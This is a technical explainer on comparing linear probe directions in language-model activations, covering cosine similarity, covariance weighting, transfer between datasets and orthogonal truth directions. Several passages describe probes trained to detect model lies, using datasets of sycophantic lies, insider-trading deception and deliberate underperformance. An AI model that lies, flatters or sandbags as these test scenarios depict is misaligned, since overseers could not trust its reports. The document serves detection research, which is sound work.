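Suppose a model's output is x₁ − x₂ and a concept moves activations along (1, 1), so the concept cannot affect the output. The dot product of the output's gradient, (1, −1), with the concept's pattern, (1, 1), is correctly 0. When Pahde and colleagues used the probe's weights instead of the pattern, the dot product depended on the angle of the background noise. The gradient gives the change in output for a given displacement, so the dot product measures the concept's effect only if the concept vector is a displacement, which a weight vector is not.

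The second use was to make a classifier stop relying on the inserted concept by retraining it with a penalty on its sensitivity to the concept's direction. The results were mixed. For ResNet18 and the timestamps, using the pattern as the direction raised accuracy on images that all carried a timestamp from 0.54 to 0.73, while using weights raised it to 0.60 at best. But the pattern also lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, a larger drop than with any of the weights. For brightness in the same network, the weights of a logistic regression did better than the pattern (0.74 against 0.67).

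### Which vector for which question

The weights are the right choice for detecting a concept in new activations, because they are trained to separate the classes. Pahde and colleagues also recommend them for classifiers that first estimate which concepts are present and then base their decision on those estimates.

The difference of means is the better choice for describing how activations change with a concept. If no labels exist and the direction came from an unsupervised method, the pattern is the better choice. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) needed such a direction to train models not to rely on a concept. They argue that the difference of means finds it if the concept shifts activations in a fixed direction and the data control for other factors. Training a probe may produce a different direction because that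 direction detects the concept more accurately. On a benchmark of bird photographs where the background indicates the class, the difference of means worked better than the probes they tried.

The difference of means is also the better direction for removing a concept. In dataset A of the first example, deleting the component of the activations along the weights (1, −0.9) leaves the class means different, and a new probe on what remains has an AUROC of 0.63. Deleting the component along δ = (1, 0) makes the class means equal, so Cov(x, y) is zero and a least-squares probe can't distinguish the classes. A nonlinear classifier might still distinguish them by the shapes of their distributions.

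Steering means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The difference of means is also the natural first choice here, because it moves activations the way the concept does in the data. In dataset A, the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along δ but only 0.32 along the weights, so a step of length 1 along the weights is more than three standard deviations and may produce activations that do not otherwise occur in the network.

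A good description doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a steering direction for each question from the mean activations of its own two classes, and steering with these directions raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged the directions over all the questions of a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

The cosine between a logistic-regression direction for one concept and a difference of means for another depends on the difference in method as well as on how the concepts are related. The logistic-regression direction is used to read a concept from the activations, while the difference of means is how the activations shift with the concept. In the study of 150 probes, the cosine between the two was only about 0.23 to 0.30 even for one concept on one dataset. A cosine of 0.25 between a logistic-regression direction for deception and a difference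 of means for sycophancy would therefore not show whether the two concepts are related. There is no fixed correction for the difference in method, because the two kinds of vector can be close when the regression has a strong penalty or the activations vary about equally in all directions.

The solution is to compute the same kind of vector for both concepts. If only the probe weights are available for one concept, multiplying them by the covariance of the probe's training activations gives a pattern that can be compared with the other concept's difference of means.

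### What patterns pick up besides the concept

A pattern includes everything that correlates with the label. If the harmful requests in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, the difference of means points partly along the direction for length. Suppose one concept moves the first coordinate by 1 and another moves the second coordinate by 1. In both datasets, the positive examples are also longer, which moves the third coordinate by 2. The differences of means are then (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8 although the concepts are orthogonal.

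Weights don't solve this problem, because request length helps predict the label and a probe will use it. Haufe and colleagues note that neither kind of vector can separate processes that are correlated in the data, and that weights can also be large on channels unrelated to any process of interest. Separating the processes requires suitable data, such as pairs of requests that differ in harmfulness but match in length and topic.

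A coordinate that correlates only weakly with the label can dominate a pattern if it is large. In a dataset with equally many positives and negatives, suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.05 with the label. Its class means differ by 2 × 0.05 × 100 = 10. The class means of a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.7 differ by only 1.4, although that coordinate is a far better indicator of the concept. This can easily happen with the few very large coordinates of a residual stream.

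Haufe and colleagues suggest looking at correlations with the label in such cases, which amounts to dividing each coordinate's mean difference by its standard deviation. But in their simulation, the correlations recovered the true layout less well (0.87) than the patterns did, because the strong distractor hid the signal in the corner where the two overlapped.

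## Weighting the cosine by the data's covariance

The plain cosine gives every coordinate the same weight, although a coordinate that hardly varies from input to input can hardly change any probe's score. The covariance-weighted cosine corrects for this. It replaces the dot product u·v with uᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on a dataset that the researcher chooses:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)).

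It also goes by the name Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which Ying and colleagues trace to work on face recognition from 2003.

### The correlation between two probes' scores

Let two probes have the scores u·x + b and v·x + c. The offsets don't affect how the scores vary, so if x̃ is an activation minus the mean activation, the covariance of the scores is the average of (u·x̃)(v·x̃). That average is uᵀΣv. The variances of the scores are uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv for the same reason. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation of the scores, which is exactly the formula above. In code, it takes one line:

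```
np.corrcoef(X @ u, X @ v)[0, 1]
```

The calculation needs no labels and no 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Each probe can score the inputs through its own preprocessing, so there is no need to map its weights back to the raw activation space. The correlation exists even for a probe on length-normalised activations, which has no raw weight vector.

The product uᵀΣv is also the dot product of *u* with Σv, the activation pattern of the other probe. So the covariance-weighted cosine compares one probe's weights with the other's activation pattern, and the result is the same if the probes are swapped.

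In the example with a mean difference of (1, 0) and a nuisance correlation of +0.9 in dataset A and −0.9 in dataset B, the Fisher weights were (1, −0.9) and (1, 0.9), with a plain cosine of 0.10. To weight the cosine by dataset A, we need the covariance of all its activations, both classes together. With equal classes, each class mean lies 0.5 from the overall mean along the first coordinate, which adds 0.25 to that coordinate's variance. The variances are therefore 1.25 and 1, and the covariance is 0.9. This gives

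uᵀΣv = 0.44, uᵀΣu = 0.44, vᵀΣv = 3.68,

and a weighted cosine of 0.44 / √(0.44 × 3.68) = 0.35. Dataset B gives the same value by symmetry.

The weighted cosine of two random weight vectors varies more than their plain cosine. Its standard deviation is about 1/√k, where *k* is the effective number of directions that carry the data's variance. If *k* is 100, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a weighted cosine of 0.15 between two probes is unremarkable.

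### Why a change of coordinates leaves it alone

Suppose that an invertible matrix A and a shift *t* turn every activation *x* into Ax + t. The weight vector that gives the same scores in the new coordinates is A⁻ᵀu, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ. Since the scores are the same, so is their correlation. The matrices confirm it, because the new covariance is AΣAᵀ and

(A⁻ᵀu)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ) (A⁻ᵀv) = uᵀ A⁻¹A Σ AᵀA⁻ᵀ v = uᵀΣv.

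The dot product in the plain cosine becomes uᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹v. The cosine stays the same for all pairs of vectors only if AᵀA is a multiple of the identity, meaning A is a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling.

Changing the units of the second coordinate in the example moves the plain cosine almost from one end of its range to the other, while every score stays the same.

| Second coordinate | Weights of the two probes | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine on dataset A |
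|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 10 | (1, −0.09) and (1, 0.09) | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Unchanged | (1, −0.9) and (1, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Divided by 10 | (1, −9) and (1, 9) | −0.98 | 0.35 |

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* makes the same distinction for two networks with identical outputs. A probe carried from one network's last layer to the other's has different weights but gives each input the same score. The paper argues that a claim about what a representation contains should not depend on which network's coordinates the researcher uses. The weighted cosine meets that standard if the researcher computes the covariance in the same coordinates as the weights.

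Differences of means need the opposite weighting, by the inverse covariance, when they are used to describe the data rather than as probes. Applying A to the data changes a difference of means from δ to Aδ, so the invariant product of two of them is δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance between two points uses the same weighting.

### Label vectors with a cosine of 1 or −1

Covariance weighting does not remove another ambiguity in a network's output layer. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the model's last internal vector with that token's label vector. As with the rows of a softmax probe, adding the same vector to every label vector leaves the probabilities unchanged. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that for any two different label vectors, there is a model with the same probabilities as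 the original for every input in which their cosine is 1, and another in which it is −1.

The proof consists of choosing a vector to add to both label vectors, *p* and *q*. Adding −(p + q)/2 gives (p − q)/2 and (q − p)/2, which point in opposite directions. Adding −p + (q − p)/2 gives (q − p)/2 and 3(q − p)/2, which point in the same direction. In Nielsen's worked example, the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) start with a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) turns them into (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), while adding (−1.25, −0.25) turns them into (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75).

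Weighting by the covariance doesn't help here, because parallel vectors have a weighted cosine of 1 or −1 whatever the covariance. The invariance above covers changes to the activations that leave each score unchanged. It doesn't cover adding the same vector to every label's vector, which changes the scores and preserves only the differences between them.

Centring, which subtracts the average label vector from all of them, makes the cosine unique but doesn't connect it to the probabilities. Nielsen gives an example with five centred label vectors in two dimensions. Two of them, (−0.9, 0.3) and (−0.9, −0.3), have a cosine of 0.8 but can never tie for the highest probability, because a third label at (−1, 0) lies between them and has a higher probability than both. Yet (−0.9, 0.3) can tie for the highest probability with a label at (1.4, 1), although their cosine is about −0.6. Giving all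 the vectors the same length doesn't fix this either.

The extended version of this work, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), shows that the cosines between all *differences* of label vectors determine which rankings of the labels a softmax model can produce. If the model switches each label on or off independently, the cosines between the label vectors themselves determine which combinations of labels can occur. A binary probe's weight vector is already a difference between two label vectors, so the theorem poses no problem for it.

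### From the weighted cosine to the AUROC

Ying and colleagues first noticed in their work on truthfulness that the weighted cosine predicts transfer almost perfectly, and Ying and colleagues later worked out why. Take a probe *w* that someone trained elsewhere and a target dataset with equally many positives and negatives. Let δ be the target's difference of means and Σ_w its within-class covariance. The theory rests on two numbers:

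s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣ_w w) and z = √(δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ).

The signal-to-noise ratio *s* is the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The Fisher distance *z* is the largest *s* that any linear probe can reach on the target, and the target's Fisher direction r = Σ_w⁻¹δ reaches it.

If the scores in each class are Gaussian, the score of a random positive minus that of a random negative is Gaussian too, with mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣ_w w. The probability that this difference is above zero is

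AUROC = Φ(s / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For the weighted cosine between *w* and *r*, we need the total covariance, which is Σ = Σ_w + ¼δδᵀ for balanced classes. We can scale *w* so that wᵀΣ_w w = 1, which makes w·δ equal to *s*. Then

wᵀΣr = s(1 + z²/4), wᵀΣw = 1 + s²/4, rᵀΣr = z²(1 + z²/4),

and the weighted cosine is

cos_Σ(w, r) = (s / z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)).

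When *z* is large, this approaches s / √(4 + s²), which is the correlation between the probe's scores and the labels, coded as 0 and 1. For any *z*, the weighted cosine is the correlation of *w*'s scores with the labels divided by the correlation of *r*'s scores with the labels.

In the two-dataset example, probe B has s = 0.54 on dataset A, where the best possible value is z = 2.29. The closed form gives 0.35 again. The AUROC is Φ(0.38) = 0.65 for probe B and Φ(1.62) = 0.95 for probe A.

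Both the AUROC and the weighted cosine are S-shaped functions of *s*. The AUROC flattens because it has little room to rise once the classes hardly overlap, and the cosine flattens because it cannot exceed 1. They flatten at similar rates, so most of the curvature cancels when the AUROC is plotted against the cosine. The table compares this curve for large *z* with its tangent at *s* = 0, which has slope 1/√π ≈ 0.564.

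| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The curve has to bend beyond that point, since the line would reach an AUROC of 1.06 at a cosine of 1. For negative *s*, both quantities mirror these values.

### Three models and 24 datasets

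To test the theory, Ying and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on the gender of a text's author or subject, and eight standard text-classification tasks such as sentiment and topic. They used three language models, and four layers in the largest. For each target dataset, they trained the reference probe and computed the covariance on one half of the data, and measured the AUROC of the other datasets' probes on the second half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in AUROC explained by a linear fit on the cosine. The middle column uses the variances of the coordinates but not the covariances between them.

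| Condition | Weighted by full covariance | Weighted by variances only | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, layer 33, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| The same, layers 20, 50 and 65 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Layer 33, gender | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Layer 33, text classification | 0.94 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

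The plain cosine has some relation to transfer on the gender datasets but almost none on the text-classification tasks. Weighting by variances alone is the same as computing the plain cosine in standardised coordinates, so the middle column also shows that standardising the activations doesn't fix the plain cosine. To predict transfer, the weighting also has to include how the coordinates vary together.

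The line does not depend much on the scores being exactly Gaussian. Most of the score distributions were close to Gaussian, and simulations with clearly non-Gaussian scores still gave a nearly straight line. All the tests used two-class problems and the residual streams of language models, so the results may not carry over to other settings.

### Whose covariance

The weighted cosine of two probes depends on the dataset. Suppose that the second coordinate in the example tracks how formal a request is. The two probes have a weighted cosine of 0.35 on dataset A and also on dataset B. On an equal mixture of A and B, the nuisance correlations cancel and the weighted cosine is 0.21. On requests that are all about equally formal, so that the second coordinate has a variance of 0.01 and no correlation with the first, it is 0.99. The weight vectors are the same in every case, so a report of a weighted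 cosine should name the dataset.

When the cosine is used to study transfer, the covariance should come from the dataset the probe is being transferred to. The cosine weighted by dataset A's covariance is relevant to how well probe B works on A, and the cosine weighted by B's covariance is relevant to how well probe A works on B. The two cosines can differ a great deal in real data.

The image detectors of Willi and colleagues show how easily the two covariances get mixed up. The Gaussian formula would predict a weighted cosine of about −0.7 for the near-complete reversal on the older collection, where the AUROC was 0.094. Their value was −0.207 (the plain cosine was −0.061), but they used the covariance of the recent images, which is relevant to transfer in the other direction. Average precision in that direction was 0.52, about what random scores give. They also warn that because a linear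 probe can separate the older collection almost perfectly, the data hardly determine which of many good weight vectors the fit returns.

### Total or within-class covariance

The theory uses the total covariance, which includes the class difference. With the within-class covariance instead, the weighted cosine is exactly *s/z*. It no longer flattens as *s* grows, so the AUROC becomes an S-shaped function of the cosine, and R² in the main truthfulness condition drops from 0.98 to 0.83. In the two-dataset example, the cosine falls from 0.35 to 0.24.

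The within-class correlation is sometimes more useful than the total weighted cosine. Two accurate probes for the same labels must have correlated scores, because both give high scores to positives and low ones to negatives. Suppose the dataset is balanced and the two probes' scores are unrelated within each class. If each probe separates the class means by 4 within-class standard deviations (s = 4), the total weighted cosine is still 4/5 = 0.8. With s = 2, it is 0.5. A high total value between two good probes of one concept therefore shows little beyond the fact that both are good. The within-class correlation shows whether they also tend to give their highest scores to the same positives, as they should if they read the same feature.

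The scores for this comparison should come from inputs that neither probe was trained on. When activations have more coordinates than there are training examples, two probes can both fit the training labels almost perfectly, and their scores on those examples then agree because both match the labels.

The choice of covariance estimator matters much less. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix to reduce noise, changed R² by about 0.001 at most.

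### Where the straight line fails

When *z* is small, the slope differs between targets. At the centre it is 0.25 for *z* = 1, 0.40 for *z* = 2 and 0.47 for *z* = 3, compared with the limit of 0.56 for large *z*. In the two-dataset example it is 0.43, so the line for large *z* would predict an AUROC of 0.70 for probe B instead of 0.65. Ying and colleagues simulated targets with *z* between 0.1 and 2. For each target the points fell close to a line, but a single line through all the targets had an R² of only 0.67.

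Unequal classes also change the slope. If a share π of the target's examples is positive, the ¼ in the total covariance becomes π(1 − π). A probe with s = 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 whatever π is. With large *z*, its weighted cosine is 0.71 for balanced classes but 0.20 if only 1% of the examples are positive, because almost all the variation in the scores then comes from differences among the negatives. Probes for rare events, such as attempts to misuse a model, would therefore have low weighted cosines even when they transfer well. Giving the two classes equal total weight in the covariance avoids this.

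The most likely mistake in practice is to use a difference of means as the reference, since so many papers use that direction. Ying and colleagues found that R² then dropped to 0.79. In the two-dataset example, the difference of means on dataset A is (1, 0). Its weighted cosine with probe B, which hardly works on A, is

(1.25 + 0.81) / √(1.25 × 3.68) = 0.96.

With probe A, the best linear probe for that dataset, it is only 0.59. The difference of means doesn't cancel the nuisance, and neither does probe B on this dataset, so their scores rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to the concept. The candidate can be any kind of probe, but the reference has to be close to the target's Fisher direction.

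### Why not measure transfer directly?

Training the reference probe requires labelled examples from the target dataset, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method. Anyone with those examples can calculate the old probe's AUROC on them directly, which takes less work than training a reference probe and estimating a covariance.

The objection looks even stronger given how they computed their large values of *z*. The values were above 20 on every dataset and averaged over 100 in every condition. Even a *z* of 6 would mean an AUROC of 0.99999, but the paper reports only that the probes' AUROC on their own datasets exceeds 0.95, which for Gaussian scores requires an *s* of just 2.3. Ying and colleagues computed *z* on the same half of the data that they used for fitting, and in the 70-billion-parameter model that half always had fewer examples than the activations have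 coordinates. A linear probe can then separate the fitted examples almost perfectly, however much the underlying classes overlap.

This does not invalidate the results, because the AUROC came from the other half. But when a reference fits its examples so closely, its scores are almost the labels, so the weighted cosine is close to the correlation between the old probe's scores and those labels. The high R² is therefore probably due largely to agreement between two measures of the same probe's performance on two halves of the same dataset. For forecasting transfer, the weighted cosine adds nothing to a direct measurement.

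Ying and colleagues suggest that future work could find the reference without labels, for instance with contrast-consistent search. That method leaves the sign of its direction arbitrary, so a weighted cosine with an absolute value of 0.6 could mean an AUROC of either 0.86 or 0.14. A few labelled examples would determine the sign, but they would also give a rough direct estimate of the AUROC.

The weighted cosine is more useful when two probes already exist and the new data have no labels. A developer with two harmfulness probes can compute the correlation of their scores on a day's requests. If it is 0.95, the probes are nearly interchangeable on that traffic. If it is 0.2, at least one of them is measuring harmfulness badly or measuring something else. The correlation doesn't show which probe is right, and it can be high because both probes have the same flaw.

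### The causal inner product

An earlier paper, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024), also replaces the plain dot product, but it takes the covariance from a model's output vocabulary instead of its activations. Its argument starts from the same freedom to choose coordinates in the last layer. An invertible change of coordinates there leaves the output probabilities unchanged, and training depends only on those probabilities, so it does not single out the ordinary dot product.

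To choose a better inner product, Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary independently have orthogonal directions. They call an inner product that meets this requirement causal. Language and gender can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot, because a word cannot be changed from English into both French and Russian at once.

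Finding it directly would take a long list of such concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two freely varying concepts are independent: learning that the word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If γ is the label vector of a random word, and *g* and *h* are concept directions in the space of label vectors (such as "queen" minus "king"), the inner product they use is

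gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ h.

This inner product uses the inverse covariance because *g* and *h* are displacements between label vectors. The corresponding weight vectors are Cov(γ)⁻¹g and Cov(γ)⁻¹h, and the cosine computed with this inner product is the correlation between their scores across the vocabulary. This cosine is therefore also covariance-weighted, with the vocabulary as the dataset and each word counted once regardless of its frequency.

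A weighted cosine of 0 between two probes is a measurement on a particular set of activations. The causal inner product, however, is defined so that two freely varying concepts are orthogonal, though the formula can fail to make them so if the assumption about random words is wrong. The conditions also leave a family of inner products, with one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing among them, and they take the simplest.

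The causal inner product needs only one matrix for each model and no task data. But it doesn't predict how a probe in a middle layer will behave on a given dataset, because that depends on how the dataset's activations vary.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* found that this kind of transformation made joy and sadness look orthogonal, and did the same to groups of unrelated words. The post argues that a transformation is a poor tool for studying models if it makes opposites look orthogonal, because opposite meanings then no longer have opposite directions, and one would no longer expect steering against joy to produce sadness.

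One reason to take the criticism seriously is that the inverse covariance enlarges the directions along which the label vectors hardly vary. Noise in the estimated concept directions can then outweigh what they have in common. Weighting two probes by the covariance itself shrinks those directions, so this part of the criticism doesn't apply to it.

Probes for opposite concepts can also have a weighted cosine near zero because both concepts are rare in the data, so both scores are almost always 0. Suppose one probe gives joyful texts a score of 1 and all other texts 0, and another does the same for sad texts. If half of the texts are joyful and half are sad, the correlation of the scores is −1. If joyful, sad and neutral texts are equally common, it is −0.5. If joyful and sad texts each make up 1% of the data and the rest are neutral, it is about −0.01.

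## When one concept has several directions

Two accurate probes for one concept can have a cosine similarity of exactly 0, even with no noise and the same fitting method. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a concept may be readable along many directions at right angles to one another.

### One shift and four orthogonal probes

Suppose that a concept moves the activations by δ = (3, 3, 3, 3), and that each coordinate varies independently within a class with a standard deviation of 1. The class means are then 3 standard deviations apart on the first coordinate, so a probe that uses only that coordinate has an AUROC of 0.98. The same is true for each of the other three coordinates. Any two of these four probes have a cosine of 0 with each other, although they all detect the same shift, and each has a cosine of 0.5 with δ.

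The length of the shift limits how many such probes can exist. If w₁, w₂, … are weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, then

(w₁·δ)² + (w₂·δ)² + … ≤ |δ|².

In the example, the left side is 4 × 9 = 36, which equals |δ|². If the noise were the same in every direction, a shift of 30 standard deviations would allow 100 orthogonal probes, each with an AUROC of 0.98.

### Train a probe, remove its direction, train again

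The usual way to find such directions is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced for removing information such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call it w₁.
2. Remove the component along w₁ from every activation: x′ = x − (w₁·x) w₁. The first probe now gives every input the same score.
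3. Train a new probe on the activations x′, call its scaled weight vector w₂, and remove that component too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

The directions w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal by construction, so their cosine of 0 is not evidence about the network. Every x′ is at right angles to w₁, so any part of w₂ along w₁ would leave the scores unchanged and only add to the penalty on large weights.

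Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single vector, using the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace.

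However, the number of rounds is a poor count of separate features. Ravfogel and colleagues ranked the words by their projection onto the difference between "he" and "she", so a single direction defined the labels. Other directions remained informative because they correlate with it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did.

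Deleting the component along the difference of means makes the class means equal, but deleting the component along a probe's weights can leave them different. The procedure therefore needs extra rounds whenever the probe's weights and the difference of means point in different directions, as they usually do in language models.

### Truthfulness in ten datasets

Ying and colleagues used this method in their work on truthfulness to find out whether one direction can serve for many kinds of truth. They collected ten datasets:

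- Four contain about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. The statements are true by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, or within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A language model wrote them and the researchers filtered them.
- One contains 4,000 judgements on whether an action is wrong.
- One contains sycophantic lies. The researchers asked a model science questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. A lie is a case where the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's, which happened 8.5% of the time. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and the same expert, who this time favours the model's original answer.
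- One is the dataset described earlier, in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest.
- Three come from existing tests in which a model has a reason to lie: insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

They trained logistic-regression probes at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, on activations averaged over the response tokens. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another. For example, the probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts. But these probes were close to chance on sycophantic lies, and the sycophancy probe had an AUROC of only 0.60 on definitions.

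The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including some that transfer well.

The single probe trained on all ten datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset alone.

The gap between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods seems to grow when developers turn a base model into a chat assistant. With a stronger weight penalty, the probes Ying and colleagues trained on the four sets of statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. In the Qwen models they tested, the similarity between probe directions changed in the same way, but only with the stronger penalty.

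### General, specific and in between

Ying and colleagues looked for further general directions by repeatedly training a probe on all the datasets and projecting its direction out. The first five directions were orthogonal to one another, and each separated true from false in every dataset. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on insider trading.

They then removed directions that only some of the datasets share, 14 shared directions in all according to the main text and 22 according to the appendix. Finally, they ran the procedure on each dataset separately. Most of the remaining directions were accurate on their own dataset and near chance on the others.

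These specific directions are evidence against truth having only one direction. But a direction that works on only one dataset might detect a quirk of that dataset, such as the way a language model phrases false statements about fiction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated statements may contain such quirks.

In a further experiment, they used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which makes two class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a two-class concept, it subtracts a multiple of the difference of means from each activation. They erased one kind of truth at a time from all the activations and retrained the probes. The retrained probes failed on the erased kind, as the method guarantees. They still worked on some of the other datasets but failed on the rest, so the erased component must have included something that those datasets shared.

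Ying and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and found that groups of three to six datasets share most of the truth directions. The fit penalises the total number of dimensions, which favours sharing because a dimension shared by several datasets explains many transfer results.

They also tested whether the directions affect what a model says. They added a multiple of each direction at layer 15 of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to a factual question over a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, 14 specific directions raised the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by 0.05 (about a 5% increase in the ratio), and the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease).

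These effects are small, and a test of factual questions favours directions learned from facts. The directions are also probe weights, which usually make poor steering vectors. Still, the direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones.

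### The case for a separate truth in each task

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have many "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct on seven tasks: three sets of trivia or factual questions, reading comprehension, biology, and two sets of arithmetic problems. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, and they report similar results for two other models.

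Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5. The exception was the pair trained on two question-answering tasks, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

If this were the whole argument, the earlier sections would answer it, because plain cosines between logistic-regression weights can be low for many reasons. But Azizian and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on the cosine:

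- They trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. Performance dropped substantially on every task. On average, such a probe accepted 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones.
- They built the best probe for each task that is a weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes. It did worse than the task's own probe.
- They trained a larger nonlinear classifier, which can send different inputs to different sub-probes. It did no better on a new task than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.
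- They trained sparse probes, whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. These worked as well as the ordinary ones, but two tasks' probes mostly used different coordinates.

The results on held-out tasks are the strongest evidence here. If a network had one variable for truth, and six varied tasks were enough to find it, a probe trained on those tasks should work on the seventh. The sparse probes are weaker evidence because two probes for the same signal can use different coordinates. When several coordinates contain nearly the same information, a sparse fit keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily.

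*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses cosines and transfer tests to compare directions for correct answers on science questions, a biology exam and a test of common misconceptions in five models. No cosine exceeds 0.31, and most are below 0.17 in absolute value. The paper argues that a single generic concept of correctness would have made all three directions strongly aligned.

### What a probe trained on every task can show

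The probe trained on all ten datasets shows that a single linear direction can detect truth in every domain. It does not show that the network has one truth variable, because a probe that adds up separate features can also work in every domain.

For example, suppose there are two networks and nine domains, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. In network A, each domain's difference of means has a part of length 3 that all domains share and a part of length 6 that is unique to that domain. In network B, each difference of means has the same total length as in A, 6.7, but the domains share no part of it. The table gives the results for difference-of-means probes.

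| | Network A: shared and own parts | Network B: own parts only |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two domains' directions | 0.20 | 0 |
| AUROC of a probe on its own domain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of that probe on another domain | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Trained on all nine domains, tested on one of them | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Trained on eight domains, tested on the ninth | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The probe trained on all nine domains works well in both networks, although the domains in network B share nothing. The networks differ much more clearly when the probe is tested on a domain left out of its training data. Network A also shows that a low cosine does not rule out a shared variable. The directions for its domains have a cosine of only 0.20 with each other, within the range that *Correctness Is a Direction* reports, because each domain's own part is twice as long as the shared part.

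The weighted-sum test, as Azizian and colleagues apply it, can't distinguish the two networks. In network A, the best weighted sum of probes from six other domains has an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 1.00 for the domain's own probe. This gap shows that the domain has something of its own, but not whether it also shares something with the others.

Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all seven tasks at once. It performed only slightly worse than the single-task probes and about as well as their simple sum. They take the match with the sum as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another when added. But a shared direction would produce the same match, because seven identical probes add up to a longer copy of the same probe.

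The two studies therefore largely agree that probes transfer well among similar tasks and badly to some others, and that a joint probe does nearly as well as the separate ones. The evidence resembles network B for the step from ordinary falsehoods to sycophantic lies, and network A for the five kinds of truth.

More varied training data may help probes generalise. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalised to new tasks. Those probes may have found a shared variable, or the datasets may have covered enough separate features to include those of a new task.

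The five orthogonal general directions also don't show whether there is a single shared shift or a sum of separate shifts. Both can be read along several orthogonal directions, as the example with four coordinates shows for a single shift.

### Splitting a cosine into parts

Another way to investigate is to ask which parts of the activation space produce the cosine. Take the principal components of one dataset, divide them into groups, and let u_g and v_g be the parts of the two weight vectors that lie in group *g*. The groups are at right angles to one another, so the cosine is a sum of their contributions:

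cos(u, v) = Σ_g (u_g·v_g) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

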